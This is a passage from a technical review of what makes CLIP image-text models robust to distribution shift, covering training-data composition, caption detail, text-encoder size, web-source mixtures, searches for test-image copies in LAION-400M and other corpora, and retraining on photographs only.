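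| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet | Average on shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images and captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| Images only, then labels from text matches | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The second model is slightly less accurate on both, and its effective robustness is similar to CLIP's. The captions still supplied the labels, but only through the class names they contained. Training also needed balanced sampling, because the most common class had 280,351 images and the rarest had one. Without it, an early version reached only 15.0% on ImageNet instead of 32.1%.

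They tested the role of prompts by running over a hundred combinations of templates and class names on a trained CLIP model, including class names surrounded by random words. Some prompts increased effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate. Replacing some of the model's answers with random guesses has the same effect, because random guesses are equally poor on ImageNet and on a shifted set, and so bring the two accuracies closer together without improving either.

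Several networks pretrained on ImageNet images alone, with contrastive or closely related methods, also had little or no effective robustness. MAE, which instead learns by reconstructing hidden parts of an image, had somewhat more, though still far less than CLIP. Fang and colleagues leave the reason open.

"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" concludes that the training distribution determines CLIP's robustness almost exclusively. The paper argues that captions help indirectly, by removing the need for consistent labels and so letting developers train on a much wider range of images. The strong results of DINOv3, which learned from web images without captions, are consistent with this.

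### Captions with more detail

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* that the contrastive loss and detailed captions also contribute to robustness. In their theoretical example, most cows in a dataset stand on grass, which looks much the same in every picture, while the cows vary in shape and colour. A supervised classifier tends to rely on the grass because it is the more consistent signal.

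In the mathematical version there are two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and two numbers describe each image. The first, $z_{\text{core}}$, represents the animal and varies around $y$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The second, $z_{\text{spu}}$, represents the background and varies very little. In a share $p$ of the training images, where $p$ is close to 1, the background matches the class. In the test images it is unrelated to the class. If the captions record both numbers in full, the trained model's similarity between an image and the prompt for class $y'$ is approximately

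$$(1+\sigma^2)\,y'z_{\text{core}}+(2p-1)\,y'z_{\text{spu}}$$

The model gives the animal more weight the more it varies, because it has to match each cow picture to its own caption rather than to another cow's, and so must learn how cows differ. With $\sigma=1$, the animal has a weight of 2 and the background a weight just below 1. The model's test accuracy is then at least 81%, out of a best possible of about 85%. The supervised classifier gets at most 67%, even though it is more accurate on images like the training images (about 99% against 94%).

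If every caption is just "cow", the $\sigma^2$ term disappears and the two weights become nearly equal. Accuracy on images with the wrong background then falls from 69% to about 50%, the level of random guessing. Describing the grass in more detail makes almost no difference.

Captions can also help by mentioning secondary objects. If all pictures labelled "tree" show green leaves, a classifier may learn to associate trees with green. Some pictures of wolves have bare trees in the background, and a caption that mentions those trees gives the model evidence that trees need not be green. A supervised classifier doesn't get this evidence, because the picture is labelled only "wolf". In a second theoretical example, contrastive training reaches 100% accuracy if the captions mention enough of these secondary features, and at most 50% if they mention too few.

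The evidence from real photographs is weaker. Xue and colleagues trained small three-layer networks on top of OpenAI's frozen CLIP encoders, using MSCOCO, a set of everyday scenes with captions, and about 300,000 images from Conceptual Captions, a web collection. Replacing the captions with labels reduced robustness. But the frozen encoders had already learned from OpenAI's 400 million image-caption pairs. Training the small networks on labels may have removed some of CLIP's existing robustness, much as fine-tuning on ImageNet does, so the experiment doesn't establish that detailed captions create robustness.

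In another experiment, they trained whole models from scratch and changed the loss so that it no longer contrasted images with captions from the same class. Robustness fell, as their theory predicts. This result supports their account of the loss, but the experiment did not vary how detailed the captions were.

These results are compatible with those from ImageNet-Captions. Flickr users often write titles that say little about what an object looks like (one photograph of a rocking chair is called "SILENT ROCKER"), and ImageNet's close-ups contain few secondary objects to mention, so the theory would predict little benefit from captions there. Fang and colleagues therefore have good evidence that ordinary Flickr captions add little robustness to models trained on ImageNet's photographs, but they have not shown that other kinds of captions would fail to help. A more direct test would train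 models from scratch on the same varied web images, once with short captions and once with detailed ones.

### The size of the text encoder

Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero (2026), in *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, tested whether a larger text encoder helps CLIP, as one might expect if language were the main source of its abilities. They trained all 30 combinations of five image encoders (10 to 352 million parameters) and six text encoders (3 to 145 million) on two web collections, one of about 3 million image-caption pairs and one of about 12 million.

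For most image encoders, zero-shot accuracy rose with the size of the text encoder up to a point and then fell. On the larger collection, a standard ViT-B/16 CLIP model with a 63-million-parameter text encoder averaged 37.7% over 30 tasks, which include ImageNet and shifted versions of it. With an 18-million-parameter text encoder, it averaged 38.1%. A model that paired the 18-million-parameter text encoder with a smaller image encoder averaged 37.9%, with less than half the standard model's parameters.

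Char and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting in the text encoder. Increasing weight decay only in the text encoder, to keep its weights small, removed the decline and often raised accuracy further. Linear-probe accuracy did not fall as text encoders grew, so the match between images and class names had become worse, but the image features had not.

The scores are average accuracies, not effective robustness, and 12 million pairs is a very small dataset by current standards. On the bigger collection, the largest image encoder did best with the largest text encoder, so the best encoder sizes may be different at web scale.

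### Six web sources and their mixtures

If the training distribution matters most, comparing web sources should show which are best. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on six sources, each with 5 to 15 million image-caption pairs: YFCC (from Flickr), LAION, Conceptual Captions, RedCaps (from Reddit), Shutterstock and WIT (from Wikipedia). In plots of accuracy on a shifted test set against ImageNet accuracy, models trained on the same source fell on one line, but for most shifted sets the line differed between sources.

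No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, and RedCaps gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock were clearly ahead of the others on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-V2, models trained on all six sources fell on the same line relating ImageNet accuracy to ImageNet-V2 accuracy. The experiments did not include ImageNet-A.

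Models trained on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION fell on a line between those for the two sources, so mixing the data did not combine the strengths of each. Using all 30 million pairs gave the same intermediate line, and changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one source's to the other's. Averaging the outputs of two separately trained models had the same effect as mixing their data, so developers can predict the robustness of a mixture before spending the compute to train on it.

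A simple model with two classes helps to explain this. Suppose that in each dataset a direction $\theta$ in the space of image features separates the classes, and a number $\rho$ says how clear the separation is. Let ImageNet have direction $\theta_1$ and clarity $\rho_1$, and let the shifted set have $\theta_2$ and $\rho_2$. For a classifier trained on data with direction $\theta$, Nguyen and colleagues show that

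$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}})}{\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}})}\approx\frac{\cos(\theta_2,\theta)\,\rho_2}{\cos(\theta_1,\theta)\,\rho_1}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts accuracies to the probit scale. The number of training images and the details of the training method cancel out. What remains is how closely the training data's direction agrees with the direction of each test set. A mixture has a direction between those of its sources, so it has an intermediate slope.

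Mixing sources can still be useful when it produces an intermediate line. A developer who expects both sketches and unusual viewpoints may prefer a model that is fairly good at both. Adding a source also adds data, which can raise accuracy on every test set even while effective robustness falls.

The 30-million-pair mixture had 7.5% as many images as OpenAI used to train CLIP, and the other experiments used at most a few per cent as many. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the findings should still apply at larger scale, because models trained on random samples as small as 1% of a dataset fall on the same line as models trained on all of it. That is reasonable for comparing whole sources, but less certain for rare kinds of image, because a small sample may contain too few examples for a model to learn anything from them.

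### OpenAI's CLIP and the LAION-400M version

Mayilvahanan and colleagues' measurements allow a full-scale comparison of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 with its LAION-400M counterpart. The two models are within half a point of each other on ImageNet, but the LAION-400M model is almost ten points worse on ImageNet-A and seven points better on ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet accuracy doesn't predict either difference. The models share an image-encoder design and were trained on about the same number of images, so neither factor can explain the differences. This fits the finding that different sources help on different tests.

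However, the comparison is less controlled than an experiment, because two teams trained the models with different code and there is only one model from each corpus. Miller and colleagues found that training choices usually move models along the line, so the corpus is the most likely cause of the difference on ImageNet-Sketch. That argument is weaker for ImageNet-A, where the linear trend does not hold.

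The comparison also doesn't show how the corpora differ. LAION-400M may contain more sketches, better captions for its sketches, or copies of the test images. The corpora aren't independent, because LAION used OpenAI's CLIP to check its image-caption pairs. Photographs with small or partly hidden objects might fail that check more often, which could make LAION-400M worse preparation for ImageNet-A, but these scores alone aren't enough to test that explanation.

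### Filtering a single pool of images

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more controlled way to study such choices. It fixed the model design, training code and amount of computation, and varied only which image-caption pairs were selected from a pool of 12.8 billion. The pairs came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team had removed images that closely matched those in the test sets, about 3% of what they downloaded, so copied test images are unlikely to explain the results.

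Smaller but better-chosen training sets gave more accurate models. The table below shows the results with the full pool and a ViT-L/14 model. The last column is the average over the four shifted sets plus ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-O, a companion to ImageNet-A.

| Selection | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Six-set average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 12.8 billion | 72.3 | 61.2 |
| LAION-2B's rules | 1.3 billion | 75.5 | 63.7 |
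| Best 30% by CLIP score | 3.8 billion | 76.4 | 65.5 |
| CLIP score and resemblance to ImageNet | 1.4 billion | 79.2 | 67.9 |

The CLIP score is the similarity between an image and its caption, as computed by one of OpenAI's models. The last filter also keeps only images in the groups of similar images closest to ImageNet's training photographs. All four models trained on 12.8 billion examples, counting repeats, so those with smaller sets used each pair several times. In smaller experiments, selecting pairs at random did not improve accuracy, so the benefit comes from which pairs the filters keep.

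The best filter raised accuracy by 6.9 points on ImageNet and 6.7 on the six-set average. These similar gains don't show whether the filter increased effective robustness or only produced a better classifier. An average over six sets can also hide opposite changes on individual sets, like those between OpenAI's CLIP and the LAION-400M version.

Two of the simpler filters do suggest a trade-off. One keeps pairs whose captions contain the name of an ImageNet class, and the other keeps images that resemble ImageNet's photographs. With a pool of 1.28 billion pairs, the image filter gave 57.2% accuracy on ImageNet and 45.4% on the six shifted sets, while the caption filter gave 56.1% and 46.5%. With a pool one-tenth as large, the image filter was again better on ImageNet and slightly worse on the shifted sets. Choosing images that look like ImageNet's may therefore improve accuracy on ImageNet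 partly at the expense of accuracy on unfamiliar images.

Gadre and colleagues also compared corpora by training the same ViT-L/14 design on each with the same amount of computation. The LAION-400M model scored 72.8% on ImageNet, and the LAION-2B model, trained on a corpus with more than five times as many pairs, scored 73.1%. OpenAI's corpus gave 75.5%, and the 1.4 billion pairs chosen by the best filter gave 79.2%. At this level of computation, the choice of data mattered much more than the number of distinct pairs.

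### What makes a training distribution better

Fang and colleagues describe CLIP's training distribution as more diverse than ImageNet's, but they do not define or measure diversity. The experiments on mixtures suggest that diversity is not the whole explanation. A model trained on a mixture of Flickr and LAION images has lower effective robustness than one trained on the better source alone, even though the mixture covers a wider range of material. In the two-class model, the important property of the training data is how closely they match the test set.

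Different sources help on different tests, possibly because each source resembles the tests it helps with. Shutterstock offers many illustrations, which may help with sketches, while RedCaps consists mostly of photographs taken by ordinary people, which may help with ObjectNet's household scenes. But the two sources also differ in their captions, the objects they show and the quality of their images, so attributing a result to "the distribution" doesn't identify which difference caused it. To separate the possible causes, researchers need to remove a single kind of image from one corpus and keep the rest fixed.

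## Searches for copies of test images in training corpora

A training corpus can easily contain test images from ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, because those pictures were already online. A model trained on a test image with a caption naming the object may have memorized the answer, in which case its score overstates how well it handles new images. Anyone with access to the corpus can search it for such copies.

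### How a search works

Websites crop, resize and compress pictures, so comparing files byte by byte would miss most copies. Researchers compare image vectors instead. They pass every training image and every test image through the same encoder $f$, and for each test image $t$ they look for the most similar image in the training set $D$:

$$s(t)=\max_{x\in D}\cos\big(f(t),f(x)\big)$$

They flag the test image if $s(t)$ exceeds a chosen cut-off, and ideally then inspect the flagged pairs by eye. Each step can introduce errors.

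Which altered copies a search finds depends on the encoder it uses. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, altered 5,000 photographs and searched for the originals among about 32,000. A CLIP encoder worked well for crops, horizontal flips, noise and resizing. DINOv2 worked better for changed colours but worse for crops and rotations. Such encoders also give similar embeddings to pictures with similar content, so a search can flag two different photographs of the same object as copies.

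An exact search for the nearest neighbour of every ImageNet-Sketch image among 377 million training images would take about 19 trillion comparisons, so researchers use an index that finds close vectors quickly but can miss the closest one. When Ramos and colleagues put all of LAION-400M into one index, it retrieved matches poorly, so they had to build a separate index for every million images.

Lowering the cut-off finds more copies but also lets through more false matches. With a cut-off of 0.98, Ramos and colleagues found every unaltered photograph but only 8% of the altered ones. Lowering it to 0.95 raised the share of altered photographs found to 16%. Some of their alterations were severe, such as inverted colours, so a search for ordinary web copies should miss fewer. At 0.95, at most about two in every ten million pairs were false matches. At that rate, each test image would have about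 85 false matches among the roughly 407 million images in LAION-400M. The real rate must be far lower, because most test images had no match at all. Still, a cut-off that works on 32,000 photographs may let through many false matches in a corpus almost 13,000 times as large.

*Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions for Visually Grounded Understanding* (2026) describes a search for copies of test images with a specialised copy-detection model, which flagged 1,195 pairs. When people inspected the pairs, they confirmed only 15 test images as copies. The search followed the procedure that Gadre and colleagues used to clean DataComp's pool, so many of the images they removed were probably not copies either. False matches do little harm when cleaning a corpus, but they would badly inflate a count of copies.

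*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result for medical images. Of 20 flagged pairs, at most one was an exact copy. The others showed different patients in the same view, such as a frontal chest X-ray.

### Near-duplicates in LAION-400M

Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched LAION-400M and ImageNet's own training set for near-duplicates of test images, which are copies that differ only by small changes such as a crop or shift. They counted a test image as having a near-duplicate if any training image was within a distance of 0.05 of it in a CLIP model's vector space.

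| Test set | Images | With a near-duplicate in ImageNet's training set | With a near-duplicate in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 50,000 | 1,336 (2.67%) | 70 (0.14%) |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 18 (0.04%) | 1,553 (3.1%) |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 104 (0.35%) | 297 (1.0%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 (0.13%) | 5 (0.07%) |
| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

ImageNet-Sketch has by far the most copies in LAION-400M, which makes sense because its images came from Google Images. But almost as large a share of ImageNet's validation set has copies in ImageNet's own training set, and researchers have used that validation set to compare classifiers for years. The result for ObjectNet is also unsurprising, because crowd workers took its photographs for the dataset.

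Many of the 297 ImageNet-R images with copies in LAION-400M may be drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. If such drawings make up about a third of ImageNet-R and have copies at the same 3.1% rate, they would account for about 300 images, or essentially all of those found. This rough estimate suggests that LAION-400M contains very few copies of ImageNet-R's images of toys, tattoos and sculptures.

The search did not cover all of LAION-400M because some links were broken, so a model trained on the full corpus may have seen up to about a tenth more copies than the search found.

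### The most that the copies could have added

Let $d$ be the share of test images with a copy in the training data, $a_c$ the model's accuracy on those images and $a_r$ its accuracy on the rest. Its score is

$$a=d\,a_c+(1-d)\,a_r$$

In the worst case, the model would have misclassified every copied image without the copy. Its score would then fall by $d\,a_c$, which cannot exceed $d$, so the share of copied images, $d$, is an upper bound on what the copies added. The table compares this bound with the lead of the CLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M over the ImageNet-trained ResNet-101.

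| Test set | Most that detected copies could add, in points | CLIP's lead over ResNet-101, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.1 | 21.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 1.0 | 33.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.07 | 17.2 |
| ObjectNet | 0 | 7.3 |

In the worst case, the detected copies explain about a seventh of the lead on ImageNet-Sketch and almost none of it on the other test sets. The true effect on ImageNet-Sketch is probably smaller. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report 69% accuracy on sketches with copies in the training data and 35% on sketches without any similar training image. If the copied sketches would otherwise have scored 35%, the copies added about one point to overall accuracy.

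These bounds depend on the counts, which differed greatly between two teams. Ramos and colleagues searched LAION-400M for ImageNet's validation images and found 271 with an identical counterpart, or 2,281 if near-identical ones are included. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found 70. The teams used different CLIP encoders, whose cosine similarities may not be on the same scale. The 2,281 figure also includes many pairs that aren't copies, because the near-identical images often show the same person or object in a different pose.

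If the counts for the shifted sets are too low by the same factor, the bounds rise. Counting only identical images, the factor is about four, and the bounds become 12 points on ImageNet-Sketch, four on ImageNet-R and 0.3 on ImageNet-A. If near-identical images are also counted, the factor is 33, and the bounds become nearly 100 points on ImageNet-Sketch, 32 on ImageNet-R and two on ImageNet-A. Copies therefore can't explain the gains on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet under any of these counts. Whether they can explain the gains on ImageNet-Sketch, and to some extent ImageNet-R, depends on how similar two pictures must be to count as copies.

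The calculation also assumes that a copy helps only with its own test image. A copied drawing of a goldfish may also help a model recognise other drawings of goldfish, but a web corpus contains many such drawings whether or not any of them is in a test set.

### Why accuracy is higher on images with close neighbours

Mayilvahanan and colleagues grouped the sketches by $s(t)$, their similarity to the nearest training image. Accuracy was 35% on sketches with a similarity of about 0.38 and 69% on those with a similarity close to 1, which looks like evidence of memorisation.

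Some sketches are more typical than others. A plain side view of a goldfish resembles many drawings on the web, and a model could probably classify it correctly without having seen that particular drawing. A very unusual drawing of a goldfish resembles fewer images and is also harder to recognise. Measuring similarity with vectors from a CLIP model may strengthen this link between similarity and accuracy. If that model represents a drawing badly, the drawing may end up far from images that people would consider similar, and a related CLIP model is likely to misclassify it.

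LAION-400M contains almost no copies of images from ImageNet-A or ObjectNet. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also found a strong correlation between similarity and accuracy on these sets, so the correlation can arise without copies.

Ramos and colleagues compared a LAION-trained CLIP model's accuracy across groups of ImageNet validation images. It scored 54.2% on the full set, 60.2% on the 271 images with an identical counterpart and 67.7% on all 2,281 with an identical or near-identical one. They take this as a sign that the model benefits from having seen the images. But its accuracy on images with only a near-identical counterpart works out to about 69%. If the model did better mainly because it remembered particular images, it should have done best on the identical ones.

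Their evidence from another task is more consistent with memorisation. They tested how often the model ranked a photograph's correct caption first among 31,783 captions. It did so for 45.6% of photographs with an identical copy in LAION-400M and 36.0% of those without one. The advantage fell to about two points when they included near-identical photographs.

Copies can also lower a score. Of the 789 ImageNet validation photographs with an identical counterpart in ImageNet's training set, 778 have a different label there. A ResNet-50 got 29% of these right, compared with 83% of a random sample of 789. Ramos and colleagues conclude that the network had memorised the training labels. Some of the photographs may also be ambiguous. A picture of a desk with a monitor on it, for example, could reasonably have either label. Leaving all 789 out of the validation set raised the network's accuracy from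 80.4% to 81.2%. Similarly, a copy in CLIP's training data gives away the answer only if its caption names the right class.

One way to separate memorisation from typicality is to test a model that never saw the corpus. If it also does better on the flagged images, they are probably just easier. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* reports that two of four recent models did better on flagged images than on the others, two did worse, and an uncontaminated model showed a gap within the same range. For the sketches, a ResNet trained on ImageNet could serve as the uncontaminated model. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also ran a more direct test, removing the similar images and retraining CLIP.

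### OpenAI's search of CLIP's training data

*Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) concludes that a comprehensive analysis of leaked test images is infeasible because OpenAI keeps CLIP's training images private. The main evidence is therefore OpenAI's own analysis in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP.

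OpenAI's researchers built a duplicate detector and used it to divide each test set into images with and without a match in the training data. They then compared accuracy on the full set with accuracy on the images without a match. The median overlap across test sets was 2.2% and the mean was 3.2%. The highest was 21.5%, on Country211, which tests recognition of the country where a photograph was taken. They found no overlap with ObjectNet, which was newer than the training data. Overlap seldom changed a test set's overall accuracy by more than 0.1 points, and the largest increase was 0.6 points.

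OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that they could not check how many copies the detector missed among 400 million images, and that the matched images may be easier or harder than the rest. If the matched images are harder, any benefit from training on them could be hidden.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticises the analysis for assuming that matched images come from the same distribution as the rest of the test set. The paper reports a separate search of a small subset of CLIP's training data and argues that similar images there improve CLIP's scores on natural distribution shifts. That is plausible, but finding similar images does not establish how much they raised accuracy. The claim is also broader than OpenAI's, which concerned copies.

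OpenAI's typical overlap is close to the 3.1% that Mayilvahanan and colleagues found for ImageNet-Sketch in LAION-400M. Ramos and colleagues counted near-identical images in the same corpus and found a wider range for other test sets, from 1.8% of Flickr30k to 10.7% of OpenImages. Their survey does not include the four shifted test sets.

### What developers disclose about newer corpora

The highest scores come from newer models trained on other data, so the LAION-400M counts do not apply to them directly. Their developers disclose far too little for a reader to repeat the calculation.

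Google trained SigLIP 2 on WebLI, its collection of 10 billion images. In *SigLIP 2*, Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) explain how they mixed languages and filtered the data to reduce social biases, but their description of the data doesn't mention copies of test images. *PaLI* (2022), an earlier Google paper, reports that its researchers searched WebLI for near-duplicates of images in 68 common vision datasets, including the test portions, and removed 0.36% of the collection, or about 36 million images. SigLIP 2 probably benefits from this cleaning, but it covers ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch only if they were among the 68 datasets.

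For PE-Core, Bolya and colleagues selected publicly available image-caption pairs with MetaCLIP, a method that uses only the text. This avoids deliberately favouring images that look like a benchmark's, but it does not keep copies out. Bolya and colleagues mention no search for test images in their description of the image data. Outsiders would need the list of selected pairs to run one, but Meta released only the models, the code and a video dataset.

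Siméoni and colleagues built part of DINOv3's training data by searching their pool of Instagram pictures for images similar to those in a set of "seed datasets". The procedure resembles a search for duplicates, except that it kept the matches for training instead of removing them. They say that this part of the data covers concepts relevant to later tasks, but their account of the procedure does not name the seed datasets or mention removing copies of test images.

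In their shorter training runs, choosing images that resemble research datasets raised accuracy on iNaturalist 2021, a test of plant and animal species, from 70.1% to 86.0%. It hardly changed accuracy on ObjectNet. Instagram may also contain few exact copies of test images. Ramos and colleagues note that an earlier team found less than 1% overlap between a different Instagram collection and each of four standard test sets, including ImageNet.

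Despite these gaps, copies are unlikely to explain most of the newer models' progress. PE-Core leads ResNet-101 by between 49 points (on ImageNet-Sketch) and 88 points (on ImageNet-A). Copies alone could produce those gains only if PE-Core's training data contained at least the same percentage of each test set. For ImageNet-Sketch, that is 16 times the share found in LAION-400M. PE-Core's corpus is about 13 times as large as LAION-400M, so it may well contain copies of more sketches, but many of the additional images are probably more copies of the same popular pictures.

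Small differences between models are much less reliable. PE-Core leads SigLIP 2 by 2.1 points on ImageNet-A, or about 160 photographs. Copies could account for the whole lead if PE-Core's corpus contained about 160 more of the test photographs than SigLIP 2's and each one turned a wrong answer into a right one.

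## Retraining after similar images or whole styles are removed

A training corpus can help a model recognise the sketches in a test set without containing copies of them, because it may contain thousands of other sketches. The presence of many training images in a test set's style is called domain contamination. The most direct way to measure its effect is to remove those images, retrain CLIP from scratch and compare the scores. Two teams with several members in common have done this with parts of LAION-400M, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that close resemblance between training and test images explains only a small part of CLIP's accuracy. A year later, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* reported that CLIP loses more than half its accuracy on renditions when trained only on photographs.

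### Matching ImageNet's distance from the test images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues wanted a version of LAION that was no closer to the test images than ImageNet is. For each test image $t$, they calculated $g(t)$, its similarity to the closest photograph in ImageNet's training set. They call the collection of these values for a test set the similarity gap between ImageNet and that set. They then removed every LAION image whose similarity to at least one test image $t$ was greater than $g(t)$. Suppose that the ImageNet photograph closest to a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.60 to it. A LAION sketch of a dog with a similarity of 0.75 would be removed, while a sketch of a wolf with a similarity of 0.58 would stay unless it was too similar to another test image.

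To save computation, the researchers started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without duplicates or near-duplicates. Training on it instead of the full collection lowered accuracy by less than one point on each of the four shifted sets. They also added ImageNet's own training photographs, with captions such as "a photo of a goldfish", so that the pruned corpus would be exactly as close to each test image as ImageNet is. Then they trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 on each version.

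| Test set used for the pruning | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 23.3 | 44.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 22.7 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 23.4 | 45.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.14 million | 68.9 | 50.3 | 72.4 | 23.0 | 44.4 |
| ObjectNet | 0.27 million | 68.8 | 50.1 | 72.8 | 22.7 | 43.7 |
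| All four, ImageNet validation and ImageNet-V2 | 12.4 million | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 22.2 | 44.4 |

Removing 8.3 million images lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points to 44.8%, which is still about 30 points above the line for ImageNet-trained models (roughly 14% here). Accuracy on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet barely changed. The 0.3-point drop on ObjectNet is probably noise, because ObjectNet scores vary by more than a point between the rows even when the pruning was unrelated to ObjectNet.

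Without the added ImageNet photographs, pruning against ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on that set by almost the same amount, from 48.6% to 43.2%, so the photographs don't explain the result.

Far more images had to be removed for the two sets of renditions, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, because LAION contains much closer matches for them. The most similar training image was in LAION-200M rather than ImageNet for 97% of images in ImageNet-Sketch and 87% in ImageNet-R, compared with 62% in ObjectNet and 46% in ImageNet-A.

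This method controls how close the nearest training image is, but not how many images are nearly as close. Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted the images whose similarity to a test sketch was within 10% of the limit, and found about 8.9 million in the pruned LAION and 131,000 in ImageNet. A model trained on the pruned LAION could therefore still learn from millions of images that resembled the test sketches, though none very closely.

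In another experiment, they removed 50, 100 or 150 million images from LAION-200M, starting with those most similar to ImageNet-Sketch. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell much faster than after random removal, which shows that such images matter in large numbers. Removing the 100 million least similar images did not lower it. Removing the similar images did not have the same effect on two tests of digit recognition, and in several cases raised accuracy there, so the similar images were not simply of better quality.

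Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not claim to measure how CLIP handles a style it has never seen. That would require a classifier to find every sketch in the corpus, and they thought it unclear what counts as a sketch. A picture of a tattoo, for example, shows a drawing but is usually also a photograph of an arm.

### Sorting LAION into photographs and renditions

The later team built such a classifier for *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. One researcher labelled 19,000 images from LAION-200M and 1,000 from each of twelve test sets as natural, rendition or ambiguous, based mainly on texture. Images that preserved fine texture counted as natural, including blurry photographs and realistic computer graphics, while those with flat or simplified textures counted as renditions. Ambiguous images had elements of both, such as a tattoo on a clearly visible hand, or of neither, such as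 images that were mostly text. When two colleagues relabelled 3,000 images, the majority vote agreed with the original label for 93% of them.

The team trained several classifiers on these labels and kept two, one for finding photographs and one for finding renditions. Each gives an image a confidence score, and the team accepted only images above a threshold. They set the threshold so that 98% of the accepted validation images were correct (the precision). Because the threshold was so strict, the classifiers accepted only 41% of the photographs in the validation set and 35% of the renditions.

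Applying them to LAION-200M produced LAION-Natural, with 57 million photographs, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million renditions. The other 127 million images, almost two-thirds of the corpus, went into neither dataset.

At 98% precision, about a million of the 57 million images in LAION-Natural may have been included by mistake. Some of these may be renditions, so a model trained on the dataset has probably seen a few drawings. This may slightly raise its accuracy on renditions.

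### Photographs among the renditions

The hand labels also show how consistent the original test sets are. These are the counts for 1,000 images from each.

| Test set | Natural | Rendition | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 934 | 16 | 50 |
| ImageNet-A | 974 | 7 | 19 |
| ObjectNet | 917 | 2 | 81 |
| ImageNet-R | 22 | 859 | 119 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49 | 937 | 14 |

About 5% of ImageNet-Sketch and 2% of ImageNet-R are ordinary photographs, which a model can get right without recognising any rendition. At their default thresholds, the automatic classifiers classify 9.8% of ImageNet-R as natural, over four times the hand count. The hand count seems more trustworthy, because ImageNet-R includes photographs of toys, sculptures and embroidery, which have real textures, and a classifier that relies on texture may well misclassify them as natural images.

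The team also used the strict thresholds to clean the test sets, keeping 15,847 of ImageNet-R's 30,000 images and 34,564 of ImageNet-Sketch's 50,889. Most of the discarded images were removed because the classifiers were not confident enough about them, not because they were misplaced. The cleaned ImageNet-R may therefore have a smaller share of toys and sculptures and a larger share of flat drawings than the original, so results on both versions are worth reading together.

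### CLIP trained only on photographs

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* compares CLIP models that differ only in the 57 million images they were trained on. One training set is LAION-Natural, and another is a random sample of LAION-200M. Two more are versions of LAION-Natural with 13 million and 16 million of its photographs replaced by images from LAION-Rendition.

They averaged accuracy over five sets of photographs, including ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and seven sets of renditions, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Most of the other sets come from DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles: photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art, infographics and quick doodles.

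| Training images | Photographs, original sets | Renditions, original sets | Photographs, cleaned sets | Renditions, cleaned sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 36.9 | 22.0 | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 36.9 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 42.1 |
| Random LAION sample | 37.6 | 40.7 | 37.0 | 39.6 |

On the cleaned sets of renditions, the model trained only on photographs (LAION-Natural) scores 17.8%, which is 55% lower than the 39.6% scored by the model trained on a random sample. The gap is already 46% on the original sets, so cleaning only enlarges it. On photographs, the two models are within three points of each other, and the LAION-Natural model scores higher on the cleaned photograph sets.

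Effective robustness on renditions also falls, bringing CLIP much closer to the line for ImageNet-trained networks. To check whether the few renditions in ImageNet had raised that line, the team trained ResNet-50s on about a million ImageNet images that their classifier had labeled as natural. These networks did about as well on every test set as those trained on ordinary ImageNet samples.

Mixing renditions into the training data restores the missing ability with little loss of accuracy on photographs. Replacing 13 million photographs with renditions raises accuracy on the cleaned renditions by 23 points and lowers it on the cleaned photographs by less than one point. Three million more renditions add only 1.3 points.

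In smaller experiments, the team varied the ratio of photographs to renditions and looked for the best combined accuracy on both. The text gives the best ratio as one to three photographs per rendition, but a figure caption gives it as one to three renditions per photograph. Both ranges include equal numbers of each.

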